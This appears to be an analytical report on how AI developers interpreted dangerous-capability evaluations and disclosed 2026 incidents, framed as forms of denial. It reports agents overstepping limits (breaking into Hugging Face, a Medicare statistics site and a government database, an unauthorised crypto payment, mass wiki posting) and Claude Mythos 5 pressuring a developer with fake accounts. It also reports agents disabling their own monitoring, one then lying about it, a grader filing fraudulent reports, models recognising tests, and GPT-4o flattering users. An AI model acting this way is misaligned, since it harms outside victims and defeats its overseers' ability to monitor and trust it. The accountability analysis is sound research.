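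Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, found that in 2025 they seldom explained how their evaluation results supported their conclusions. OpenAI's o3 model matched or outperformed human experts on three of four biology tests, yet OpenAI judged it to be just short of the High threshold and did not explain what result would have changed that judgment. Google DeepMind supported its conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Pro with six multiple-choice tests, without human scores for comparison. For Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic listed thresholds for many tests but mostly did not explain what they meant or which ones its conclusion depended on. Stein-Perlman acknowledged that the companies might have had better reasons than they published.

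He also found signs that companies had not drawn out their models' full ability. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, one set of scores rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research went from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, examined biological testing at eight companies. Models scored almost perfectly on most of the published question sets, so those sets could no longer distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. For many of the other tests, the companies gave too little detail for readers to interpret the results. In one trial, Anthropic set its threshold for concern at five times the score of people who had only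 the internet. Those people scored 25%, which would put the threshold at 125%, and Anthropic did not say in the system card whether a score that high was possible. Four of the eight companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had released no information about whether they ran such tests.

Ho and Berg concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that AI could help amateurs make bioweapons, largely because the tests revealed so little. For the same reason, they thought nobody could rule out the danger. A company that cites the lack of strong evidence as a sign of safety is making the same mistake the Deepwater Horizon crew made with the kill line.

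Some later verdicts came with better explanations, which let readers see what the judgments depended on even if they disagreed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reports that the model scored 48% on a virology test where experts average 22%, and that it crossed all six of the company's lines in computational biology for the first time. Anthropic still judged it to be below the next weapons threshold, partly because of a trial in which biologists with doctorates used the model to plan the reconstruction of a difficult virus. Their plans averaged 6.6 critical failures out of a possible 18. The company also admitted that it had a limited understanding of who might attempt an attack and what they would need.

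### How little a run of failures rules out

System cards often report that a model failed every attempt at a dangerous task. If a model fails 50 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence, because a model with that rate would fail all 50 about 5% of the time (0.942^50 ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a 1% success rate at the same confidence level takes 299 failures in a row.

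| Attempts, all of them failures | Highest true success rate still compatible, at 95% confidence | Chance that a model with a true rate of 1% would produce this result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 61% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | Less than one in a trillion |

Whether a 1% success rate matters depends on how much an attacker loses with each failed attempt. An attacker who can try a thousand times without being noticed would expect about ten successes, but one who has to spend months in a laboratory on each attempt would probably give up.

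In the summer of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran a hacking test on Claude Mythos 5. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If that was the true rate, a tester who stopped after five runs would have had a 31% chance of seeing no such actions.

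These calculations favor the developer, because fifty attempts at one task reveal little about a different task, and the limit of 5.8% applies only to the model as the testers prompted and equipped it. OpenAI accepts this in its framework, which treats any one round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do. Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) objects that a company needs a ceiling to call a model safe. A company can accurately report that a model failed 50 times, but it engages in interpretive denial if it turns this into "it cannot do it" while knowing how few attempts it made.

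### GPT-5.3-Codex and the wording OpenAI called ambiguous

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists each capability threshold with the harm it could lead to and the safeguards OpenAI will require. A model reaches the High threshold for hacking ability if it removes an existing bottleneck to large-scale cyberattacks, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. At that threshold, OpenAI requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment means that a model acts against its developers' intent, for example by deceiving them.

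The dispute is over the phrase "in conjunction with" in the column about harms. OpenAI warns there that a model able to evade the company's monitoring could, in conjunction with long-range autonomy, undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software released in February 2026, was the first to pass all three of the company's hacking tests. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model's cybersecurity capability was High but would treat it as High because it could not rule this out. This was a cautious decision, since OpenAI could easily have dismissed the improvement over the previous version as noise. The previous version had fallen short on consistency,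 scoring 87% on that test compared with the new model's 90%. With 34 challenges and three attempts at each, the gap is about three attempts out of 102.

However, the company did not apply the misalignment safeguards. In a note in the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that its framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy. It had seen no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, but it admitted that it had no robust test for it and was relying on substitutes. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and conceded in the card that this would not adequately protect against the risks of internal use.

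In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California law. The law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and said its internal Safety Advisory Group had confirmed the finding on autonomy.

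The framework's wording supports the critics' reading. OpenAI put other conditions in the safeguards column, such as "for external deployment", so it could have put autonomy there too. The best argument for OpenAI is that the safeguard is meant to prevent the harm in the neighbouring column, which arises only if the model can act alone for long periods. OpenAI can also point to a separate table, which requires a report on misalignment safeguards for any model with long-range autonomy and a High rating in any category. If a High rating were enough by itself, that rule would be largely redundant for hacking, though it would still add something for biology.

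The ambiguity existed before the result. When the framework came out in April 2025, Stein-Perlman wrote that High hacking ability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards. But OpenAI settled the question in its own favour, in the same document that announced the result.

The evidence on GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy was mixed. *Model Evaluation*, by the outside testing firm Irregular, found that the model did not complete any multi-stage attack and was weak at long-term planning. But OpenAI's system card reports that American government testers saw it still making progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours. Those testers may have been guiding it, so this does not prove that it could have worked alone.

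If the critics' reading is right, this was implicatory denial, because OpenAI accepted the High rating but not the safeguard attached to it. OpenAI's explanation shows two of the four signs, since it came with the result and changed how the criterion applied. A third sign is partly present, because OpenAI had not built a proper test of the ability on which its exemption depended. The company disclosed all of this, and critics built much of their case from its system card. OpenAI could have avoided most of the dispute by amending the framework before the release.

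The exemption became harder to defend in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and reportedly operated on their own for days. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...*, asked OpenAI whether those models had reached Critical, the level at which the framework requires the company to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not answer directly but promised a technical report. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the models had reached Critical on a plain reading of the definition, but saw room for dispute because one part of it refers to flaws "of all severity levels".

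OpenAI was more forthcoming about its next model, Astra. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), it announced preliminary evidence that the then-unreleased model might meet the Critical threshold. It also introduced misalignment monitoring whenever Astra is used as an agent, including during training and testing. OpenAI says this monitoring can prompt staff to interrupt a risky action, which the monitoring of GPT-5.3-Codex could not do.

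### The staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex. The relevant threshold was AI R&D-4, which a model crosses under Anthropic's framework if it can do the whole job of a junior remote researcher. The company worries that such a model could make AI progress too fast for it to assess the risks.

Automated tests could no longer rule out that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. The model had reached most of the tests' limits. On one task it made a piece of code run 427 times faster, exceeding the limit of 300 times, which Anthropic equated with 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software.

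Of the 16 respondents, 11 at first said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the five who had given worrying answers because several of their other answers seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with help. The company reported that all five had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Elsewhere the system card gives the result as 0 of 16, though it also says that some respondents thought the model might already qualify with sufficiently powerful tools.

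METR examined the survey, with access to unpublished material, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic told METR that one of the five never directly answered the question after the follow-up, so the correct count was 15 who thought the model was unlikely to meet the threshold and one unknown. The lowest answer available was "<50% chance", so Anthropic could have reported that none of the 16 employees expected the model to qualify even if all of them had put the chance at 40%.

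METR also thought the survey's wording might have influenced the answers. Respondents were told that the survey was a main input to ruling the threshold in or out, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR had no reason to think that the follow-up conversations put strong pressure on anyone, but it had seen only summaries of them.

Checking inconsistent answers was reasonable, but Anthropic checked only the alarming ones, much as students in the saliva experiment tended to do. An even-handed check would have included some of the 11 who gave reassuring answers, such as anyone who doubted that the model could replace a junior colleague but said it had greatly increased their own output. Productivity estimates in the survey ranged from 30% to 700%, so at least one of the 11 may well have fit that description.

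METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of science. Neither was available in this form when Anthropic made its decision. METR said it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic could veto publication of the review, which makes the criticisms more credible than the agreement, although METR's reasons for agreeing are easy to check.

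Counting an unanswered question as a reassuring answer was a small but clear case of interpretive denial. Anthropic was much franker in the system card as a whole, where it called the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and said it expected models to cross the threshold soon. Although its verdict was weak, Anthropic still took the main step that crossing the threshold would have required, which was to write an argument that the model was unlikely to sabotage the company's work. It published that report five days after the launch and put the risk at "very low but not negligible". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz similarly judged in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the release was correct but the system for reaching such decisions was broken, and he thought other companies' systems were worse.

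### Revised thresholds and late reports

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the April 2025 revision reduced the risk levels to two, High and Critical, and moved the risk of mass persuasion to other policies. OpenAI also moved long-range autonomy from the main list of risks to a list of research topics, saying it did not yet understand the threat well enough. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected that autonomy was developing too fast to be moved off the main list.

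That change mattered ten months later, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI measures the risks on its main list for every major release, but it had not promised to do the same for research topics. It had no robust test of long-range autonomy, and its reason for not applying the safeguards was that it lacked evidence of that ability. This could have happened without anyone planning it, because a company can decide for sensible reasons not to measure something and later treat the missing measurement as reassuring.

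Anthropic revised a biological threshold in the Opus 4.6 system card. It had treated fewer than 4.5 critical failures in the virus-planning trial as an important warning, but lowered the figure to 1.8 after consulting experts. Opus 4.6 had 6.6 failures, which is above both thresholds, so the change did not affect the decision. But the previous model had 5.6, only about one failure above the old threshold. Anthropic said the new figure better represents the difficulty of turning a written plan into physical work. This may be correct, but it would be more persuasive if the company had published the evidence behind it.

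The largest revision came the same month, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. He said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, argued that Anthropic could not bind itself while competitors were "blazing ahead".

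Karnofsky's account implies that one form of denial can replace another. If crossing a threshold means halting work worth billions, staff have a strong incentive to conclude that the model has not crossed it, which may lead to interpretive denial. Removing the penalty makes it easier to be honest about the model, but it also lets the company accept that a model is dangerous and carry on, which looks like implicatory denial from outside. Anthropic did at least change its rule openly and before announcing that a model had crossed the threshold, but in the same month it expected models to cross one soon.

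In its framework, Google promises new tests when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, it released a version of its Deep Think system that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When asked about new risk tests, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, that the existing tests applied, and that Google had carried out further safety checks. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along. If the group's inference is right, people used the new model for a week while Google pointed to its predecessor's test results, and the delay was a brief case of literal denial in the sense of leaving findings unreported.

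Gallagher's example from xAI is simpler because the threshold was a number. In August 2025 the company said it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, explaining that the limit did not apply to coding models. The explanation is less convincing because the policy had not included that exception.

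A threshold can also become less effective without being revised. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance capabilities beyond those of the company's most capable model. This reasoning is sound if the stronger model received a thorough assessment and the same safeguards are in place. But any mistake in that assessment carries over to every later model that Anthropic compares with it, a weakness NASA's reviews of the O-rings also had.

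### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness gives companies a way to discount almost any result. Critics can say that a model behaved well only because it recognised the test, while the developer can say that a model behaved badly only because it recognised that nobody would get hurt. Because both arguments are sometimes right, it is easy to choose whichever one supports a preferred conclusion.

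UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Suppose a model with this rate completes 100 tests without misbehaving. If all 100 tests are informative, its misbehaviour rate is at most about 3%, at 95% confidence. If only the four tests in which it did not consider that it might be in an evaluation are informative, its misbehaviour rate in ordinary use could be as high as 53%.

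The higher figure is a worst case, because a model can consider that something might be a test without believing it, and may behave well in either case because its training worked. It is difficult to tell whether good behaviour comes from training or from awareness of the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagreed about which of these explained why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. Counting how often a model mentions being tested does not resolve the question, because it may recognise a test without mentioning it. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic making this point about Opus 4.6, where it called a fall in such remarks "confounded".

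*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated UK AISI's hacking test in simulation to find out why the model had attacked people who had nothing to do with the task. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but the justifications it gave were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models produced similar results. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

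That advice treats good and bad results differently because a model's awareness of being tested weakens a good result more than a bad one. If a model's goal is to pass a test, recognising the test gives it a reason to behave well but no comparable reason to behave badly. This difference in treatment might look like the double standard that the four signs are meant to detect, but the model's incentives justify it, and developers can commit to the rule before they know which kind of result they will get.

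### Two cases of acknowledgement

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it treated uncertainty about the model's risks as a reason for caution. It applied AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which are security measures and safeguards against misuse for models that could significantly help people with basic training make weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it applied the protections because "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible", and called the step precautionary and provisional. Ho and Berg thought the decision was largely justified, despite their doubts about the tests.

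The same reasoning could have led to a different verdict on Opus 4.6, since Anthropic also found it difficult to determine clearly whether that model had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It announced that the model had not, but prepared the extra report anyway. The difference may be small in practice, but declaring a threshold crossed publicly commits a company to whatever its framework requires, and it could more easily stop the same precautions if it had taken them voluntarily.

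In the other case, Claude Mythos 5 misbehaved during UK AISI's hacking test, using fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. UK AISI disclosed the incident in August 2026, and in October Anthropic published its own investigation of what the behaviour showed about the model. According to XenoSpectrum, both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested.

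This is a weaker example than Opus 4, because a government body had already made the incident public and Anthropic could hardly keep quiet about it. Anthropic could still have blamed the set-up alone, since UK AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and the test ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its models for general release. But it also investigated the model.

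### The charge that companies exaggerate the danger

Some critics make the opposite accusation, that AI companies publicise danger to make their products seem powerful and to gain influence over how governments regulate them. Kayser-Bril makes a version of this accusation by contrasting AI companies with the tobacco industry. If the charge is right, a frightening system card is partly an advertisement, and looking for denial in it is the wrong way to read it.

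GPT-5.3-Codex gives some support to the charge that AI developers use alarming results for publicity. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally announced that it was the first model to reach the High level for hacking, whereas Irregular found it materially similar to its predecessors. But the model's results in OpenAI's tests crossed the company's own limits, and a cautious company would have given it the same rating. We cannot tell from the announcement alone whether the motive was caution or publicity.

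How much a disclosure harms the company is more informative. A claim that a model is exceptionally good at hacking may attract customers as well as alarm them. Confirming that a model targeted real people during a test has much less obvious commercial appeal. Strategic alarm therefore explains dramatic claims about capabilities better than it explains Anthropic's investigation of Mythos 5, though even that investigation may have earned the company a reputation for candour.

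Implicatory denial can also occur when a company sincerely warns the public about a model but does not do what its own policy requires. In February 2026 Altman publicised the High rating of GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI released the model without the misalignment safeguards that, on the critics' reading of its policy, the rating required.

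## Incident records from 2026: what developers noticed and when they acted

Developers can't choose when an incident happens the way they choose when to publish a system card. The staff on duty have to decide, sometimes within hours, what they are seeing and whether to stop it. The most detailed public record of such decisions covers the weeks before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

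### Six weeks of warnings

The models were working as agents, using software tools and carrying out long tasks without a person directing each step. During training and testing, agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet without permission, and some eventually broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a hacking test. OpenAI described the sequence of events in a technical report on 26 August.

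| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no wider response |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to the hacking test, where agents were using the message board and moving through the network | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
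| 5 to 7 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of a shared internal service | They took the service offline, revoked the agents' access and rebuilt it, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11 to 13 July | Nothing that OpenAI has reported, although the intrusion into Hugging Face was at its height | Nothing |
| 16 to 17 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the incident affected its data |
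| 19 to 20 July | A new alert led responders to the hacking test, and then to stolen Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI did not identify the team that saw the agents in late May or explain whether its members told anyone else. If they told no one, this was literal denial, even if nobody meant to hide anything. The leaders who handled the outage in July did not know about the message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of the technical report. Vaughan's structural secrecy describes this well, since one part of the company lacked a fact that another had. Normalization of deviance fits less well, because different people seem to have seen each warning, and they had only six weeks to get used to such warnings.

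The responders on 27 June knew more, having found agents using the message board and moving through the network, but the on-call staff still let the test continue. The staff probably treated the activity as a by-product of a hacking test, which would be interpretive denial. If they recognised it as a failure of containment, letting the test continue would be implicatory denial. OpenAI did not give their reasons, so we cannot be sure.

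A plausible innocent explanation is that on-call security staff mainly look for intruders, and naturally assume an alarm is false when it comes from a test in which models are supposed to hack things. That explains why nobody suspected an outside attacker, but it explains less well why the staff were content for agents to communicate when the test was meant to keep them apart. They could have asked the researchers running the test whether this was normal, and paused it in the meantime. If a breach does a hundred times as much harm as a pause, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a breach is above 1%.

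The decision to resume testing on 7 July is the hardest to defend. Agents were back on the internet early the next day. Staff had fixed the faults they knew about, and the leaders in charge did not know about the sighting from May. But only eight days before the outage investigation, OpenAI's responders had connected the same internal service with the message board and the hacking test. Even without that information, an agent taking control of a system it was only meant to use is evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, so responders presumably suspected them. They repaired the software but did not, as far as OpenAI has reported, investigate why the models had behaved this way. This was interpretive denial, because it treated a model's misbehaviour as a software fault.

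### Hindsight and OpenAI's admission

In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". In the summary it published the same day, it wrote that they "should have". The report's wording leaves room for implicatory denial because OpenAI admits only that the signals existed, whereas in the summary it also accepts responsibility.

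The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, makes a stronger claim than either version. An earlier response might have failed too, since the repairs of early July kept the agents off the internet for only a day or two. Stopping the test and not resuming it would probably have worked, but the case for doing that looks much stronger in hindsight. Given only what each group knew at the time, the silence after the May sighting is understandable, the advice of 27 June is questionable, and resuming testing was a mistake.

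Nobody at OpenAI was denying the intrusion while it happened, because nobody there knew about it. OpenAI already used software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had concentrated on coding agents and did not run the software on this test. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. The lack of monitoring also harmed OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that on 19 July OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets stored in the company's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

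OpenAI responded well once it had made the connection, telling Hugging Face the same day and the public on 21 July. It could not have kept quiet for long, because Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server while investigating. But OpenAI has also acted without outside pressure. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed.

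OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas before the Challenger launch it fell on the Thiokol engineers who opposed launching.

### The wiki and the 19 disclosed cases

Nine days after OpenAI published its technical report, outside researchers revealed that the company's agents had also written roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed this, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The site had received visits from OpenAI network addresses on 21 June, and the editing stopped the day after. This suggests that staff found the posts and stopped the agents, although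 the visits might have come from the agents themselves.

If staff did know in June, OpenAI left the finding unreported for more than ten weeks. The company said this was because it had treated misalignment as a research question. That category is less worrying than an incident involving someone else's website, so interpretive denial may have led to literal denial.

OpenAI says in its defence that no category existed for events of this kind. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* finds some merit in this, because the European Union's reporting code covers serious breaches and harms, and a dormant wiki full of agents' posts does not clearly fit. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that American transparency laws would not cover such events either. But a company can report them voluntarily, and OpenAI conceded in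 a post quoted by Gizmodo that it was "past time for us to define standards".

On 16 September OpenAI published six reports and a set of disclosure rules. The reports covered attempts to conceal mistakes, fabricate data and act without permission, according to *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (Hürriyet Daily News). By mid-October OpenAI's list had grown to 19 cases. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them only months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

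A delay in disclosing a case may be denial, but only if the developer already knew about the case. On 26 June, an agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI discovered this in September and disclosed it in mid-October, nearly four months after the payment. By then the company had known for between two and six weeks, which is a reasonable time for an investigation. OpenAI also rated two of its four newest cases "critical", so it was not placing every case in the mildest category.

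Some problems may have been discovered late partly because OpenAI relied in part on other AI models to grade its agents' work. When one agent got round the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds, the automated grader marked some of its responses correct. An employee who looked only at the scores could easily have missed the problem. In a case from 6 October, an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found in an evaluation. Incident records at companies that use such graders to search for misbehaviour could therefore contain errors that no employee introduced.

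### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. The agent retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs who knew about the breach and when, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

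| Period in 2026 | Length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach on 19 June until OpenAI's security team documented it, by 12 August | At most 54 days | Apparently nobody |
| From then until OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI |
| From the email until the prime minister's office learned of the breach | 9 days | OpenAI, and Services Australia from 11 September |

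OpenAI found the breach during a review of billions of past runs, so the first delay was a failure of monitoring. The second delay looks more like literal denial, because the company knew and did not tell the victim. OpenAI could reasonably have wanted to verify the finding first, and it had found no evidence that the agent took personal information or kept its access. But Services Australia's staff confirmed on 15 September that the weakness was still there, so somebody else could have used it during the four weeks OpenAI did not report it.

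OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an address that members of the public use to report such problems. Services Australia did not notice it for almost 36 hours. Security researchers normally use this kind of address, but they have not usually just broken into the system by accident. Presenting a break-in as a vulnerability report is a mild form of interpretive denial, although the email did state that an OpenAI model had read internal files and created a test file on the server, and it offered a briefing.

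Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI took too long to reveal the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). His own government was also slow, and the released messages show officials worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to.

OpenAI had told Hugging Face about its attack on the day it made the connection. That attack was more serious and already public, whereas nobody outside OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach. Two cases cannot show which of these differences mattered, but how quickly a company discloses an incident only it knows about is the better test of its candour.

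### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases from October that OpenAI reported on the 20th of that month. In the first, an agent doing a repair switched off automatic alerts to the security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching Slack, a workplace chat program, and it applied that instruction to the alerts. In the second, an agent moving a program to a new system disconnected the program from the monitoring software to make it match a reference version. The agent then falsely told the user that it had not removed the monitor.

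OpenAI said the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pursues its task too single-mindedly without trying to escape oversight, but said it had no "satisfying explanation". Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that the company did not consider these incidents its most severe.

OpenAI's response was closer to acknowledgement than to denial. It left open whether the benign reading was correct and began developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring. It published its account 17 days after the first case, far sooner than it had disclosed the cases from June. Settling on the benign reading and closing the matter would have been interpretive denial. The agent's false statement counts against that reading, although models also describe their own work wrongly by mistake.

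OpenAI could test the benign reading by giving agents coding tasks in which a monitor and an unrelated component, such as a spell-checker, are equally in the way. Agents that are only over-persistent should remove both about equally often, so OpenAI would need another explanation if they removed the monitor more often.

### Why OpenAI's list is longer

OpenAI has the most cases in the later count, with 19, but METR's earlier *Documented AI Agent Incidents* took 21 incidents from Anthropic's system cards and only three from an OpenAI blog post. Thirteen of the 21 concerned one model, Mythos Preview. METR warned that it could not rule out much more severe incidents that companies had failed to notice or report. It has documented 44 incidents across the major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

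The change in which company looked worse probably reflects publishing habits more than the models themselves. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both announced in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release. The simulations by Järviniemi and colleagues also suggest this explanation.

Searches up to December 2026 found no comparable list from Google. Google may have had fewer incidents, looked for them less thoroughly, or published fewer of those it found. For example, a company that had 100 incidents, noticed 20 and published five would have a much shorter list than a company that had 20, noticed 18 and published all 18.

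Comparing the time between discovery and disclosure would be fairer, since it shows how a company acted on what it knew. That comparison requires dates, which OpenAI has provided for several cases. Critics can therefore fault its decision of 7 July, but they have much less evidence for judging a company that announces only that something happened.

### What the companies leave out

OpenAI wrote the main account of its own mistakes and decided what to include. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, notes that their investigation covered only 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as relevant. Our only evidence of what the company's staff saw and decided in May, June and the first days of July is therefore the company's own account.

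OpenAI's account does not name the team that saw the agents in May or the person who decided that the test could continue, and it does not explain their reasoning. Leaving out names is reasonable, because a junior employee on call should not take the blame for a company's missing procedures. The company also has legal reasons for caution, including a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general. But it could have explained the reasoning without naming anyone.

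Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI also did not publish the instructions its researchers gave the agents. Without them, outsiders cannot judge whether the wording encouraged the agents to go beyond the test. Hugging Face's own report, published four weeks earlier, included lines of code and evidence from its systems.

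OpenAI also did not report how many similar alerts its staff had dismissed, which makes the advice of 27 June hard to judge. If staff had closed 500 alerts from hacking tests that summer and only one proved serious, the advice was an ordinary on-call judgement that turned out badly, but if they had closed only three, it was careless.

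## Warnings by AI company staff and how managers and boards responded

Employees can reveal some of what a company omits from its account of an incident, including what they told their managers beforehand. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) described emails that two OpenAI employees sent to senior executives months before the company's models attacked Hugging Face.

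### Two emails about monitoring

The two employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and so could neither tell how advanced the models were nor keep them secure. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to meet the release schedule. According to the employees, the company then added no security measures.

A longer Chinese-language account of the article, 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), includes a response from OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri. He said the company takes every safety concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them. He accepted that OpenAI needed to improve its practices faster and said it had slowed some development work. As reported, he neither confirmed nor disputed the exchange of emails.

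If the employees' account is right, this was implicatory denial. The executives gave the release date as their reason for not acting, and apparently did not argue that the monitoring was good enough or that poor monitoring was harmless. The fit is imperfect because the emails were about a missing check, not an alarming result. In that respect the decision resembles that of participants in the wiggle-room experiments who did not click the button, since a company that monitors its tests less will find less to worry about.

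The rest of the correspondence could change this reading. If the executives explained elsewhere why they thought the monitoring was adequate, then they disagreed with the employees about the risk, and we would need to know whether they had checked the monitoring. They may also have ordered protections that the two employees never heard about. The warnings would also have been less urgent if the emails concerned tests with no route to the internet.

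The exchange seems to fit a pattern, since OpenAI employees told the newspaper that staff had been raising concerns about testing for months and that the company either ignored them or acted too slowly. They also said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, make many everyday security decisions, while Sam Altman is not closely involved.

OpenAI's leaders have previously responded to public criticism by agreeing in general terms. When Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, criticised the company on leaving in May 2024, Altman and Brockman wrote that they needed to "keep elevating our safety work", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). That promise is hard to check because it includes no date or specific action. Pusateri's response was a little better, since outsiders might be able to verify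 a slowdown in development.

### Testers' unease about GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI weighed a warning against favourable numbers. The company's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), concerns an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

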